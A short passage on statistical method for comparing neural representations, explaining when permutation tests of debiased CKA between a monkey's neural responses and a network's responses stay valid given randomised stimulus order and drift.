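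Experimenters who control the order of the inputs can avoid most of these problems. A permutation test needs exchangeable inputs in only one of the two systems, and S is zero if either system has no autocorrelation. If a monkey sees distinct photographs in random order, a network's responses to that sequence do not drift. Free shuffling is then valid, and unrelated systems have an average debiased CKA of 0, even if the monkey's neurons drift. If the randomization followed a rule, such as never showing two faces in a row, the shuffled orders have to follow it too.
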